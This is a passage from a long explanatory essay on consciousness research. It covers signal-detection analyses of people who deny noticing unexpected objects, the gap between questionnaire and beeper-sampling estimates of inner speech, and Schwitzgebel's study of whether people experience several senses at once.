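To calculate sensitivity from these answers, the researchers counted "left" as "present". Among the deniers, about 72.6% of those shown the line on the left answered "left" (hits), as did 45.5% of those shown it on the right (false alarms). The difference, z(0.726) − z(0.455), is about 0.71. Choosing between two places is easier than judging whether something was there, so researchers divide by √2 to make the figures comparable, which gives a d′ of 0.51. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.85, so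 the true figure could be much smaller.

In Experiment 2, the line was red or blue, and people had to guess its colour. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 1 with more people and added confidence ratings. In Experiments 4 and 5, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle while a circle or triangle crossed the display for five seconds. The objects were black and white in Experiment 4 and orange and green in Experiment 5.

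| Experiment | People who saw an extra object | Denied noticing it | Deniers who guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | 28.6% | side 63.6% |
| 2 | 844 | 27.7% | colour 58.5% |
| 3 | 5,296 | 30.9% | side 55.8% |
| 4 | 977 | 57.3% | colour 65.4%, shape 54.1%, side 52.0% |
| 5 | 8,069 | 29.0% | colour 52.5%, shape 54.5%, side 50.6% |

In Experiment 2, one batch of deniers tended to name the wrong colour, at a time when the recruitment website was behaving oddly. With the batch included, d′ was 0.38, but the researchers think the 0.64 they get without it is probably closer to the truth.

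The high score for colour in Experiment 4 is misleading for a different reason. Some people tracked black squares and others white ones, and they missed 87% of the extra objects in the other colour but only 29% of those in the colour they were tracking. A person tracking white squares could therefore reason "I'd have noticed a white one, so it was probably black" and be right without having seen anything. This is an example of the stimulus error, and people did seem to reason this way. Among those who saw no extra object, 80% guessed it was the colour they weren't tracking. When everyone tracked white squares and the extra objects were orange or green, d′ for colour fell from 0.82 to 0.12.

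### People who were sure they saw nothing

The deniers' success might have come entirely from people who were unsure of their yes or no answer, so in Experiment 3 people rated their confidence in that answer from 0 to 3 before saying where the line had been.

| Noticed anything unusual? | Confidence | People | Chose the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 204 | 56.4% |
| No | 2 | 601 | 49.4% |
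| No | 1 | 640 | 58.8% |
| No | 0 | 189 | 65.6% |
| Yes | 0 | 25 | 68.0% |
| Yes | 1 | 189 | 85.2% |
| Yes | 2 | 771 | 92.3% |
| Yes | 3 | 2,677 | 98.6% |

Even the most confident deniers were above chance, with a d′ of 0.34. The researchers see this as evidence that the effect isn't limited to people who were unsure. This result is less solid than the rest of the table. Of the 204 answers, 115 were correct, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 25. The next most confident group was at chance. The appendix to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that when the researchers pooled the two groups, as they had planned to do if the separate groups were too small, d′ was 0.12 and fell just short of statistical significance.

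A few people may also have misread the scale. Eighteen of the 204 were highly confident that they had noticed nothing and also highly confident about which side the line was on. But among the 2,677 people who were highly confident that they had noticed something, only 1% gave the lowest confidence rating for the side, so misreading the scale seems to have been rare.

Deniers outside the most confident group showed a clearer pattern, doing better the less sure they were. A "no" alone therefore doesn't distinguish people who had some information about the line from people who had little or none.

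### How cautious were they?

Experiment 5 gives the best estimate of caution because it was the largest. Of the 8,069 people shown an orange or green object, 71% said they had noticed something, as did just over 7% of the 2,761 people shown no extra object. After a small standard correction, the hit rate is 0.71 and the false-alarm rate is 0.073, so z(H) is about 0.55 and z(FA) is about −1.45.

d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

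c = −½[0.55 + (−1.45)] = 0.45

People were therefore cautious about saying yes, even though the object had been on the screen for five seconds. They were also cautious in the other two experiments that included trials without an extra object (c = 0.31 in Experiment 2 and 0.85 in Experiment 4).

With a hit rate of 71%, though, responses would count as neutral (c = 0) only if 29% of the people shown no extra object had claimed to notice one. That many false reports would be unlikely when people had no reason to expect an extra object, so some of the "caution" may be a sensible response to how rare surprises are.

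The calculation also assumes that evidence comes in degrees. An all-or-nothing model would instead assume that each person either saw the object clearly or saw nothing, and that 7.3% of those who saw nothing said yes anyway. The formula that Landman used for his rectangles then implies that (0.71 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073), or 69% of people, saw the object. In this model, everyone who saw the object said so, and the deniers were right that they hadn't seen it. Both models fit the hits and false alarms equally well. But the deniers guessed better than chance, which is evidence against the all-or-nothing model, because they should have guessed at chance if they had all seen nothing.

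### How much the deniers knew

In Experiment 5, the largest, 1,275 of the 2,339 deniers got the shape right, only about 105 more than guessing would produce. If lucky guesses are again as common as wrong ones, 1,064 deniers guessed wrong, another 1,064 guessed right by luck, and 211 knew the shape. If those 211 really saw the object, the share of people who missed it falls from 29.0% to 26.4%. In Experiment 1, the same calculation lowers it from 28.6% to 20.9%.

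Nartker and colleagues would reject this way of counting because it sorts people into those who saw the object and those who didn't, and they think perception and awareness come in degrees. For the same reason, they don't say which deniers were really blind to the object. Someone can guess wrongly despite having some information, if noise outweighs it, or guess correctly by luck. Their result is about deniers as a group and is consistent with many of them having seen nothing at all.

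Deniers were also at chance on which side the moving objects had been, with a d′ of 0.07 in Experiment 4 and 0.03 in Experiment 5. If they had dimly seen a particular object, one might expect them to have some idea where it was. They knew a little about its colour and shape but nothing about its location, which seems more like the summary statistics that people may get from the edge of vision. Nartker and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest that only basic features such as colour may reach awareness without attention, or that people may perceive the whole object very imprecisely.

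Unlike Mack and Rock's experiments, these had no later trial on which people knew that something might appear. The researchers left such trials out because other experimenters use them to exclude people who still miss the object, and excluding those people can distort the results. Without such trials, it is harder to know how many people missed the object for some other reason, such as a small screen or a distraction at home.

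### Faint experience or unconscious information?

Nartker and colleagues favour the view that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it, and that people underreport the awareness that remains. They argue that when someone deliberately answers a question about an object's colour or shape, researchers should take the answer as evidence of conscious perception unless they have a good reason not to. They call this interpretation tentative and secondary to their main finding, which is only that people who deny noticing an object have some information about it.

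Kim and Chong also cite the study in support of partial awareness. They compare inattentional blindness with blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing things but guess correctly about them. Researchers have traditionally treated blindsight as perception without experience, but Kim and Chong suggest that it too may come from caution and a lack of graded answers. They don't rule out that some perception is unconscious.

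On the opposing interpretation, deniers had no experience of the object, and unconscious information guided their guesses. Nartker and colleagues accept that their data can be read this way. Other researchers have found that unexpected patterns can produce the same early electrical brain response in people who notice them and people who don't, and that unnoticed objects can influence how people judge the lines they are attending to. These results show that the brain processes unnoticed objects, which both sides accept.

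The signal-detection figures don't show which of the two interpretations is right. Sensitivity measures how much information people have, whether or not they experience it. The criterion is calculated as if people were judging whether an object had appeared, but they were asked whether they had noticed one. Someone with only unconscious information about the object could truthfully answer no, and the formula would still count that answer as cautious, as if the person were holding something back.

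Confidence ratings don't settle whether people who denied noticing the object had a faint experience of it either. Unsure deniers guessed better than most of the sure ones, as one would expect if they had a faint experience and half suspected it. But faint experience doesn't easily explain why the people who were most certain that they had noticed nothing also guessed better than chance. That result, if it is real, is easier to explain if the information was unconscious or if people had forgotten a brief experience. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation for deniers in general, however, because they had kept enough information to guess with.

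It would help to ask people to describe their experience on a graded scale before telling them about the extra object, as Cova and his colleagues did with letters. Asking only whether they noticed anything, and then making them guess, doesn't distinguish a vague impression from none.

### Reporting too little

If Nartker and colleagues are right, some people in these experiments underreported their experience rather than overestimating it. That doesn't mean their experience was rich. Seeing a hint of orange somewhere in the display is much less than clearly seeing an orange triangle, though even a hint is a problem for the strictest thin view.

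This caution also contrasts with Lau's experiments, in which people more readily said they saw faint stripes in places they weren't attending to. Lau's participants knew that targets would often appear and judged them on many trials, whereas Nartker's had no reason to expect an object and answered once. Inattention therefore doesn't seem to bias people consistently toward or against saying they saw something. Their readiness to say so probably depends on what they expect and what the experimenter asks.

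Some viewers in the gorilla experiment did overestimate their own attention. They exclaimed "I missed that?!" when they saw the film again, so they had evidently assumed that something so odd would catch their attention. People make a similar mistake when they predict that they will notice changes. Neither mistake shows that people were wrong about how the scene looked.

Knowing about the effect does little to prevent it. Of the people in Nartker's third experiment who had heard of studies like the gorilla film, 28% failed to report the line, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. In 2010 Simons made a sequel for viewers who were expecting the gorilla. He writes in Smithsonian Magazine that they overlooked other unexpected events because they were so busy watching for it.

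## How often people talk to themselves, picture things and feel emotions

People hold general beliefs about their inner lives, for example that they mostly think in words or that they nearly always feel some emotion. Bernard Baars has written that "Human beings talk to themselves every moment of the waking day". Russell Hurlburt and his colleagues sampled people's experience at random moments and found inner speech in 28% of the samples in an earlier study, and in about half that share in later ones. If those figures are roughly right, many people are badly mistaken about the density of their own experience.

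### A beep, some notes and an interview

Hurlburt's method is descriptive experience sampling (DES). He calls its target "pristine" experience, which is experience as it occurs in everyday life before anyone sets out to observe it. The procedure goes like this:

1. An investigator explains to the participant, with examples, what "the moment of the beep" and "inner experience" mean.
2. The participant carries a beeper through ordinary life. When it sounds, at random, they jot down notes about what they were experiencing just before. They collect about six such moments in a day.
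3. Within 24 hours, interviewers go through the moments one at a time. They open with a single question, which is what, if anything, the participant was experiencing at the moment of the beep. They avoid suggesting an answer, so they wouldn't ask whether the participant had been arguing inwardly.
4. Throughout the interview, everyone tries to set aside their presuppositions about what experience is like, and the interviewers steer the participant back whenever they drift into explanations, generalities or what happened afterwards.
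5. One interviewer writes a description of each moment, and the others comment on it and correct it.
6. The participant repeats the sampling and the interview on several more days, getting better at both.
7. Coders independently decide which kinds of experience each description contains. The rate for each kind is the share of sampled moments that contain it.

The interviews take so much effort partly because people use the same words for different things. *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience* (Hurlburt and Heavey, 2015) describes three people who all say "I was thinking". Alice means she was saying something to herself, Betty that she was seeing an image, and Carol that she had a sensation in her heart or stomach. Telling people to use "thinking" only for cognitive experiences doesn't usually change how they use the word.

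*Describing Inner Experience?*, which Hurlburt wrote with Eric Schwitzgebel in 2007, has an example of an interview clarifying what a participant meant. A woman they call Melanie was brushing her teeth when the beeper went off, and said that she had been letting her mind wander. Schwitzgebel asked whether she had been thinking about something else, such as her plans for the day. She said no, her mind had been "kind of empty" and she was absorbed in the brushing. On a questionnaire, her first answer would probably have counted as mind wandering.

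Other researchers use beepers with questionnaires, as in the Experience Sampling Method, where people answer a fixed set of questions each time a signal sounds. This avoids most problems of memory and lets researchers study many more people, but no one checks what a participant means by an answer. Hurlburt and Heavey think that questionnaires, with or without a beeper, collect an "ill-defined mixture" of experience, judgements about it and presuppositions. They accept that such studies can be useful, though not as descriptions of experience.

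### Five common kinds of experience

Five kinds of experience come up often in DES interviews:

- **Inner speaking** is saying words to oneself without making a sound.
- **Inner seeing** is seeing something in imagination.
- **Unsymbolized thinking** is having a definite thought without any words, images or other symbols. Someone might be wondering whether a friend will be late, with no sentence or picture in mind.
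- **Feelings** are experiences of emotion.
- **Sensory awareness** is attending to some sensory quality of the body or the surroundings for its own sake, such as the coldness of toothpaste.

One moment can contain several kinds of experience. Hurlburt and Heavey describe a woman called Ellen who was watching a police programme when the beeper sounded. She was inwardly yelling "Turn those sirens OFF!!" in her own voice, and was also drawn to the red and blue flashes on the left of the screen. She knew that her boyfriend was sitting next to her and that she ought to be doing her physics homework, and there was more pressure on her left calf than on her right. These last three things were left out of the description because she wasn't drawn to any of them at that moment.

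### The questionnaires and the beeper

Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, wrote a questionnaire about the same five kinds of experience, hoping to find an easier way to estimate how often they occur. It has two questions about each kind. For inner speaking, people mark one line from "Never" to "Always" to show how frequently they talk to themselves in their inner voice, and another from "None" to "All" to show what portion of their inner experience is in inner speech. The researchers score each mark from 0 to 100 and average the two.

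*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey, Lapping-Carr and colleagues, 2022) compared questionnaires with DES in the same people. In three studies, with 16, 12 and 13 participants, people completed the questionnaires first and then went through DES.

| | Mean questionnaire rate | Mean DES rate | Questionnaire ÷ DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speaking | 68.8% | 14.1% | 4.9 |
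| Inner seeing | 61.0% | 19.0% | 3.2 |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 36.2% | 12.5% | 2.9 |
| Feelings | 75.5% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Sensory awareness | 62.8% | 30.4% | 2.1 |

The participants' answers to the questionnaire weren't unusual. Heavey and colleagues had given it to 260 psychology students, whose averages were all within about five points of the participants'.

Adding up a column gives the average number of the five kinds present at any one moment. The questionnaire rates add up to 304%, which would mean that people have about three of the five going on at once, on average. The DES rates add up to 90%, or slightly less than one. If the questionnaire answers are taken literally, people describe their inner lives as more than three times as dense as they appear in the interviews.

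Hurlburt and colleagues call the two sets of estimates "irreconcilably discrepant" and think the most likely explanation is that the questionnaires overestimate. They also consider it possible that DES underestimates or that the two methods measure different things.

### Are the samples too small?

Only 41 people took part in the three studies. Whether that is enough depends on the conclusion being drawn, although critics have said it is far too few to support any.

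Suppose each person is beeped 24 times, six times on each of four days. Someone who talks to themselves 14% of the time will be doing so at about three of those beeps. Chance will often move that count up or down by one or two, so the estimate for any one person is rough. But someone who talks to themselves 69% of the time should be doing so at about 16 or 17 beeps, and chance would almost never reduce that to three. Averaged over 41 people, a gap of 55 percentage points can't be explained by when the beeper happened to sound.

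The participants could still be unrepresentative. The earlier study found a rate of 28%, which suggests that the DES rate for inner speech can differ twofold between groups. Even so, the higher figure is well under half the rate people report on the questionnaire.

Small samples matter much more when testing whether the questionnaire at least ranks people correctly, which it could do even if everyone overestimated their inner speech fivefold. Hurlburt and colleagues found correlations close to zero between people's questionnaire scores and their DES rates for inner speaking. With 12 people, though, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between −0.57 and +0.57. Each person's DES rate is also only a rough estimate, which would pull the correlation towards zero even if the questionnaire ranked people perfectly. The researchers left these correlations out of the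 main paper because they were so imprecise.

### Reading in silence

The gap is even larger for reading. Moore and Schwitzgebel (2018) found that readers reported inwardly speaking the text about 59% of the time. *Pristine Inner Experience While Silent Reading* (Brouwers, Heavey and colleagues, 2018) used DES with readers and found that they inwardly spoke the text about 3% of the time.

The readers in the DES study experienced words in about a quarter of the samples. Sometimes they were focusing on particular words in the text, and sometimes they were inwardly commenting on it or saying something unrelated, but they were hardly ever saying the text to themselves. Brouwers and colleagues attribute other researchers' higher figures to presuppositions, since people who assume that reading is silent speech will probably report it that way.

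Readers who focus on one striking word, or mutter a reply to the author, might well say yes if asked whether they had inner speech while reading. The two figures could therefore differ partly because of different ideas about what to count. Hurlburt (2018), in *On Investigating Inner Experience*, uses the discrepancy to discuss this ambiguity and other issues, including unclear timing, participants' training, sample size and the investigator's influence. The two studies differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference produced the gap.

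Moore and Schwitzgebel's readers reported more inner speech for passages with dialogue and more imagery for passages with vivid visual detail. If their reports came only from presuppositions, they probably wouldn't vary with the text in this way, unless the readers also had presuppositions about dialogue. The reports could therefore reflect real changes in experience and still be much too high overall.

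### Do the two methods measure the same thing?

It is a large assumption that a mark of 69 on a line from "Never" to "Always" means 69% of the time. A man who says something to himself for five seconds in every minute does so 960 times in a 16-hour day. He could reasonably put his mark well past the middle, but he would be talking to himself at only about one in twelve random beeps, or 8%.

Heavey and colleagues criticised an older questionnaire, the Self-Talk Scale, for using the word "often", because people often brush their teeth and hurricanes often reach the United States, yet the two happen at very different rates. Their own second question, which asks about the "portion" of inner experience, is less ambiguous. If the ambiguity of "frequently" explained the gap, answers to the second question should have been much lower. For inner speaking they were only slightly lower, at 65.9 compared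 with 70.7 among the 260 students.

But the second question is also ambiguous, because it asks about a portion of *inner experience*, while DES measures a portion of all sampled moments. Some people may not count watching television or chatting to a friend as inner experience. If such activities fill half of someone's day, and inner speech fills two-thirds of the other half, that person talks to themselves a third of the time. That would explain a good part of the gap for inner speaking, though not all of it.

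The Self-Talk Scale is a worse match for DES. People rate how often they talk to themselves in 16 situations, such as when they should have done something differently. Someone who always does so in those situations might rarely be in them, so a high score is weak evidence that they spend much of the day talking to themselves. Random beeps don't by themselves make DES underestimate self-talk. Critics have argued that they must, because self-talk is nearly always a response to a particular event and the beeps don't target such events. But if these events fill a tenth of the day, about a tenth of the beeps will land on them, which is what an estimate for the whole day needs.

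The more serious possibility is that the two methods count different things as experience. DES counts only what people are drawn to or occupied with at the moment of the beep. Ellen's knowledge of her neglected homework didn't count, and a faint unease about it wouldn't have counted either unless it stood out. But someone who has been worried all week might reasonably say on a questionnaire that they almost always have feelings. Feelings have the largest ratio in the table, as one would expect if people included background moods in their questionnaire answers.

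Hurlburt and Heavey say that pristine experience is only one kind of experience, so the low DES rates in the table are compatible with both the rich view and the thin view. Someone who holds the rich view can say that a background mood and a quiet inner murmur are in experience throughout the day, and that DES records them only when they come forward. Someone who holds the thin view will reply that a mood nobody notices at a given moment isn't experienced at that moment. The rates do weigh against the more specific belief that words, images and emotions are at the *centre* of experience most of the time, but it isn't clear how many people who fill in the questionnaire mean to say that.

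### How much could DES miss?

DES would have to miss about four out of five instances of inner speaking to account for the whole gap. It might miss some in several ways.

People may not mention things that seem irrelevant. Uttl and Kisinger (2010) showed people videos of car accidents and found that they rarely volunteered that the road had been dry, although they were almost always right when asked directly whether it had been wet. Someone who has just described a feeling of panic might similarly leave out a few unimportant words that they had thought. Researchers who ask only a single opening question accept this possibility because asking about inner speech at every beep could lead people to report it when it wasn't there.

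Memory is another problem. Participants make notes at once, but the interview can come almost a day later, and a few murmured words are easy to forget. Participants may also remember things they didn't experience. When discussing Melanie's toothbrushing, Schwitzgebel worried that she might have noticed the cold bathroom floor after the beep, then inferred that she must have been feeling it before. Hurlburt conceded that Melanie couldn't be confident she had never done this, only that she had tried not to. Such errors would raise the DES rate for sensory awareness, which is the highest of the five.

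According to Weisberg, in *Review of Russell T. Hurlburt's & Eric Schwitzgebel's Describing Inner Experience?*, Schwitzgebel gave five general reasons to distrust introspection:

- Experience changes quickly and rarely holds still for inspection.
- People have little practice at observing it in detail.
- They borrow most of their words for it from words for outside things, so that "sweet" describes both the sweet and the taste of it.
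- Attending to an experience may alter it, and much introspection is really memory.
- Theories about the mind shape what people think they find.

DES addresses several of these problems by training people, questioning their choice of words and concentrating on single moments. Schwitzgebel thinks the influence of theory is the hardest to remove. He compares DES reports to eyewitness testimony, which can be confident and detailed but wrong. Hurlburt replied that he had dealt with all these problems many times over the years, and that nobody had a better method.

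### Do the interviewers train reports away?

Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) report that many people, including consciousness researchers, begin DES believing that they talk to themselves frequently or all the time and end up convinced that they rarely or never do. Hurlburt interprets this change as learning, but a sceptic could say that the participants had picked up which answers the interviewers would accept.

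Hurlburt and Heavey write that the interviewers' job is to be sceptical of claims such as Ellen's that she was yelling particular words to herself. If interviewers question "I was saying it in words" harder than "I just had the thought", participants may gradually stop reporting words. This could happen without the interviewers intending or noticing it.

In his defence, Hurlburt says that participants don't feel pushed, that they are free to say they don't know, and that the results often surprise both them and the interviewer. The participants' surprise shows that they aren't just repeating what they believed before, but the new belief could still be wrong, because people can be surprised by a conclusion that someone else has led them to. The interviewer's surprise is better evidence, though an investigator who has found little inner speech for decades is unlikely to be surprised by finding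 little of it again.

Independent coding doesn't correct for the interviewer's influence. If two coders agree that a description contains inner speaking, they have shown that different people can apply the category in the same way, but both are working from the same interview. If the interviewer talked the participant out of reporting a sentence, both coders will correctly find no sentence in the description.

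A direct test would randomly assign participants to trained interviewers with opposite beliefs about how common inner speech is. If the rates were the same, the objection would be much weaker.

In *More than one voice* (2014), Alderson-Day and Fernyhough responded to the 2013 paper by arguing that the study of inner speech needs a variety of methods. Hurlburt and Heavey wrote their 2015 paper partly in reply. They set out four requirements and maintain that other methods fall short on all of them: keeping to specific moments, keeping to pristine experience, setting presuppositions aside and building up participants' skill.

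Alderson-Day and Fernyhough also compared a general questionnaire with random sampling in *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, using a smartphone app instead of interviews. People endorsed statements about inner speech less when the app asked about a particular moment than when the questionnaire asked about their experience in general. Since no interviewer could have influenced the app reports, at least part of the gap between general beliefs and sampled moments must have another source. The two researchers later worked with Hurlburt on studies that used DES with people in a brain scanner.

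### How could people be so wrong?

It seems odd that anyone could be wrong by a factor of four or five about their own everyday experience. Hurlburt and his colleagues have suggested several explanations, and the refrigerator-light error is another.

People may misreport their inner lives because they never learn to describe them accurately. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner pointed out that other people can't correct talk about private events as they correct talk about public ones. A parent can correct a child who calls a red ball green, but not one who says "I was thinking" about a sensation in their stomach, so the word never acquires a settled meaning. Someone who reports on a questionnaire that they "think in words" may be using the only label they have for many kinds of experience.

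People also assume they already know how often they talk to themselves. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey suspect that inner speech has had so little careful study because everyone relies on their own casual observations of it. Hurlburt and Heavey call these presuppositions "mini or maxi delusions" because, they say, argument alone doesn't remove them. In their view, people need to compare the belief with one moment of experience after another, so they emphasize repeating the procedure.

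The refrigerator-light error is easy to make here because checking for an experience can produce it. People who wonder whether they talk to themselves often ask the question in words, which is itself talking to themselves. Asking themselves whether they feel anything can prompt them to look for a feeling.

These explanations make somewhat different predictions. If vocabulary is the main problem, a careful definition should lower questionnaire estimates before anyone carries a beeper. If the refrigerator light is the main problem, definitions should have little effect, and estimates should fall only when people are asked about moments they weren't already monitoring. Comparing questionnaires with DES can't separate the two, because DES gives participants both better definitions and surprise questions.

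### People who say they have no inner voice

The same dispute has come up recently over people who say they have no inner speech, which Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) call anendophasia. In their study, people who reported very little inner speech did worse on a test of verbal working memory than people who reported a lot, and were slower and less accurate at judging whether words rhyme.

People's questionnaire answers about their inner speech were related to differences in how they performed, which is some evidence that such general reports at least partly reflect what goes on in their minds. But the result concerns only how people rank against one another, so nearly everyone could still be greatly overestimating how often they talk to themselves.

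Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that the result is an original contribution but denies that it shows that anyone completely lacks inner speech. A low score does not mean someone has none, and people could do badly at rhymes for other reasons.

Both papers cite DES findings as support. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, Hurlburt (2026) replied that they had overlooked the distinction between validity and fidelity. Psychologists validate a test of something nobody observes directly, such as intelligence, by showing that its scores relate to other measures as a theory predicts. Hurlburt says anendophasia is instead a fact about what someone's experience is like, so a method for studying it should be judged by whether it describes that experience faithfully, as DES aspires to do. On his view, a test of rhyming can't establish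 that a person has no inner speech, however well it correlates with what they say.

The distinction is useful, but it makes DES harder to check. Researchers can find out whether a test predicts what it should, but the fidelity of a description depends on an experience that is over and that only one person had. Weisberg concludes from the 2007 book that DES is better at establishing broad features of experience than at settling the finer points that philosophers dispute. Hurlburt himself told Schwitzgebel that pressing for small details had helped bring down the introspective psychology of a century ago.

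It is hard to tell from a few days of sampling whether someone has any inner speech at all. A person who reported none in 24 random beeps might still be doing it up to about 12% of the time, since at that rate all 24 beeps would miss it about once in twenty tries. The average rate of inner speech in the 2022 studies was 14%.

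## How many senses are in experience at once

Hurlburt's interviews leave out whatever people weren't drawn to at the beep, so they can't show whether people were also dimly feeling their chairs or hearing the traffic. Schwitzgebel borrowed Hurlburt's beepers to find out whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, or only when something makes them think of their feet.

On the rich view, people feel their shoes all the time, at least dimly, while on the thin view they feel them only when they attend to them. James wrote that people feel every change in the body, "acutely or obscurely", the moment it happens. But as Schwitzgebel later pointed out, James also counted the pressure of clothes and shoes, in the same book, among the things that drop out of consciousness because they hardly change.

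Some researchers doubt that people ever have experiences in two senses at the same instant. *Is consciousness multisensory?* (2014) finds little of the evidence one would expect if people experienced sights, sounds and touches together, and tentatively endorses the view that they don't. On this view, people at the cinema see and hear by turns, switching too quickly to notice. But the missing evidence is only weak support, because fast switching would be hard to distinguish from simultaneous experience in an experiment.

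### Why the obvious methods fail

People who ask themselves whether they feel their feet will feel them, and the refrigerator-light error is to conclude that they felt them before they asked. James, Searle and Jaynes all consulted their own experience, but James and Searle came to the opposite conclusion from Jaynes. Schwitzgebel assumes that their experiences didn't differ so much that James and Searle felt every part of their bodies while Jaynes "lived largely in blankness".

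Experiments like the gorilla film don't settle the matter either, because people may dimly experience things that they don't report. Missing one object also doesn't show that a whole sense has dropped out of experience, since someone who overlooked the extra shape in Mack and Rock's experiment may still have experienced the plain background behind it.

Results that seem to favour the rich view have a similar limitation. People can take in the general character of a scene while concentrating on something else on the same screen, but they may do so by spreading a little attention across the whole screen. It is harder to tell whether they also experience the picture on the wall behind the screen, or the chair against their back.

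Using brain recordings to test whether people feel an unattended foot involves circular reasoning. Researchers could compare the brain's response to the foot with its response to things that people definitely experience, such as an object they are looking at closely. The two responses will share some features and not others, and to know which features matter, researchers would already have to know whether people feel the foot. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Is there Consciousness Outside Attention?*, also finds it hard to see how either first-person or third-person data could settle the dispute.

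### Beepers with a different question

Schwitzgebel thought reports about the moment just before a surprise signal were the best evidence available, though he doubted they would be decisive. He recruited 21 people: eleven philosophy graduate students, five undergraduates and five others, including a schoolteacher and a statistics professor. Following Hurlburt's basic procedure, they heard beeps at random times, immediately took notes on the last undisturbed moment before each beep, and were interviewed about it. Most did this over four days.

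Each person had one of five assignments:

- report any experience at all (four people)
- report whether they had any visual experience (five people)
- report whether they had any experience of touch (four people)
- report whether they had any experience in the far right of the visual field, starting 18 degrees from the point of gaze (four people)
- report whether they had any experience of touch in the left foot (four people).

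People in the last four groups knew before the beep what to look for, so they didn't lose several seconds hearing and understanding a question. They wrote down yes or no first, then the details.

In the interviews, Schwitzgebel broke the usual rule that participants should know as little as possible about a study's purpose. He explained both views, argued against whatever each person seemed to believe, and raised doubts about reports of experience and reports of its absence. He thought that everyone comes to this question with assumptions, and that it was better to expose people to both sides than to let their unspoken theories guide them.

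He also needed to know whether people who denied having any visual experience meant they had none at all or just nothing worth mentioning, so he gave them a thought experiment about "phenomenal blindness". He first distinguished seeing blackness, as people do in a dark room, from having no visual experience at all, as with whatever is behind one's head. He then asked them to imagine a twin exactly like them but without visual experience, and to say whether the twin's experience could have been the same as theirs in the moment before the beep. Anyone who had even a vague impression of the room would have to say no. For touch, he asked them to imagine a numb twin. A few people rejected the exercise, but most found it helpful.

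This makes the denials more informative than a bare "I didn't notice" in the gorilla experiment. But people who said yes faced no equally strict test, so the twin could change doubtful answers only from no to yes.

### What people reported

The percentages below leave out moments when people were undecided or had been thinking about the experiment. "Touch" includes pain, posture and other bodily sensations, because people had trouble telling them apart.

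| Experience just before the beep | People | Reported it every time | Median rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any visual experience | 13 | 8 | 100% | 56–100% |
| Far right of the visual field | 4 | 0 | 63% | 50–89% |
| Any touch | 8 | 0 | 76.5% | 50–89% |
| Touch in the left foot | 4 | 0 | 49% | 16–92% |

The 13 people reported visual experience at 174 of 191 moments, or 91%. Five of them said at least once that they had none. The lowest rate, 56%, came from an undergraduate who Schwitzgebel suspected hadn't understood the question.

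Three of the four people who reported on everything said they had visual experience at every moment they could decide about, and touch at about three-quarters of them. If they were right, they were experiencing at least two senses at once most of the time.

The four left-foot participants reported feeling the foot 18%, 80%, 16% and 92% of the time. Their experiences may really differ this much, but they may also differ in what they count as feeling the foot. The man with the highest rate said he rarely felt his foot separately. He had a general sense of his body's posture and what it was touching, and the foot was a small part of that.

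People's reports also depended on the question they were asked. The eight people who reported on touch in general, or on their whole experience, rarely mentioned their left foot. Perhaps asking about the foot led people to feel it, or perhaps people who aren't asked about their feet feel them but don't mention them.

Taken at face value, the results fit a moderate view, on which experience extends well beyond what people attend to but doesn't include every major sense all the time. James's remark would imply that people experience touch at every moment, but nobody reported that. All but one of the participants, however, were confident at least once that they had experienced something they weren't attending to. People going about their day also seem unlikely to have been attending to their left foot even 16% of the time, unless wearing the beeper changed what they attended to.

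### Did expectations decide the answers?

Schwitzgebel checked whether the eleven people initially inclined towards the rich view reported experience at or above the median rate, and whether the ten inclined towards the thin view reported it below the median. The reports matched people's inclinations in 17 of 29 cases, with people counted twice if they had reported on two kinds of experience. A match at least this good would occur by chance about three times in ten.

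This is only weak reassurance, because with so few cases, statistical significance would have required about 20 matches, and expectations could have had a moderate effect without reaching it. They may have affected the reports about vision, since all three people who leaned firmly towards the thin view denied having any visual experience at least once, compared with two of the eight who leaned towards the rich view. But the left-foot results went the other way. The rich-inclined participant reported feeling the foot 18% of the time, and the most firmly thin-inclined one reported feeling it 92% of the time.

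People inclined towards the rich view were surprised by moments when a sense seemed to be missing altogether, and those inclined towards the thin view were surprised to find experience where they had expected none. By the end, everyone held some kind of moderate view. If the reports are right, some people overestimate how many senses they experience at once and others underestimate it, and this group had roughly equal numbers of each.

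An interviewer who argues against everyone's starting view could produce the same movement towards the middle. To check for this, Schwitzgebel compared the first and last days of sampling and found that 20 of the 29 cases stayed on the same side of the median. But most participants had already heard the case for both views before their first beep, so any early influence wouldn't show up in this comparison.

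### How the reports could be too rich

Wearing the beeper may make people notice their bodies more. Schwitzgebel thinks a large effect would have made the rates rise as people got into the habit of noticing, or fall as they got used to the beeper. Instead, between the first and last days, rates rose in eight cases, fell in eight and stayed the same in 13. But the beeper probably did affect the left-foot group. He discarded eight moments because the person had been thinking about the experiment, and seven of them came from two of the four people in that group. He could discard only the moments when people realised they had been thinking about it.

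People might also get the timing wrong, reporting something they felt just after the beep or the last thing they remember feeling. If experience switches rapidly between senses, they might combine a sight and a touch from slightly different instants. Schwitzgebel kept reminding participants that he wanted the last undisturbed moment before the beep, and they thought they could usually identify it. But Hurlburt says that people given this instruction still report things like "I was startled by the beep" or "I was feeling grumpy all day" on their first day, so his team discards first-day reports. Schwitzgebel kept them, though the stable rates suggest that this made little difference to the averages.

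Schwitzgebel, who conducted the interviews, favoured the rich view when he started, and this could also have affected the results. When he asked participants at the end to guess which view he favoured, 13 guessed the thin view and seven the rich one. Hurlburt, who appears to favour the thin view, listened to recordings of the interviews and thought them even-handed. Schwitzgebel would still like a researcher who favours the thin view to repeat the study.

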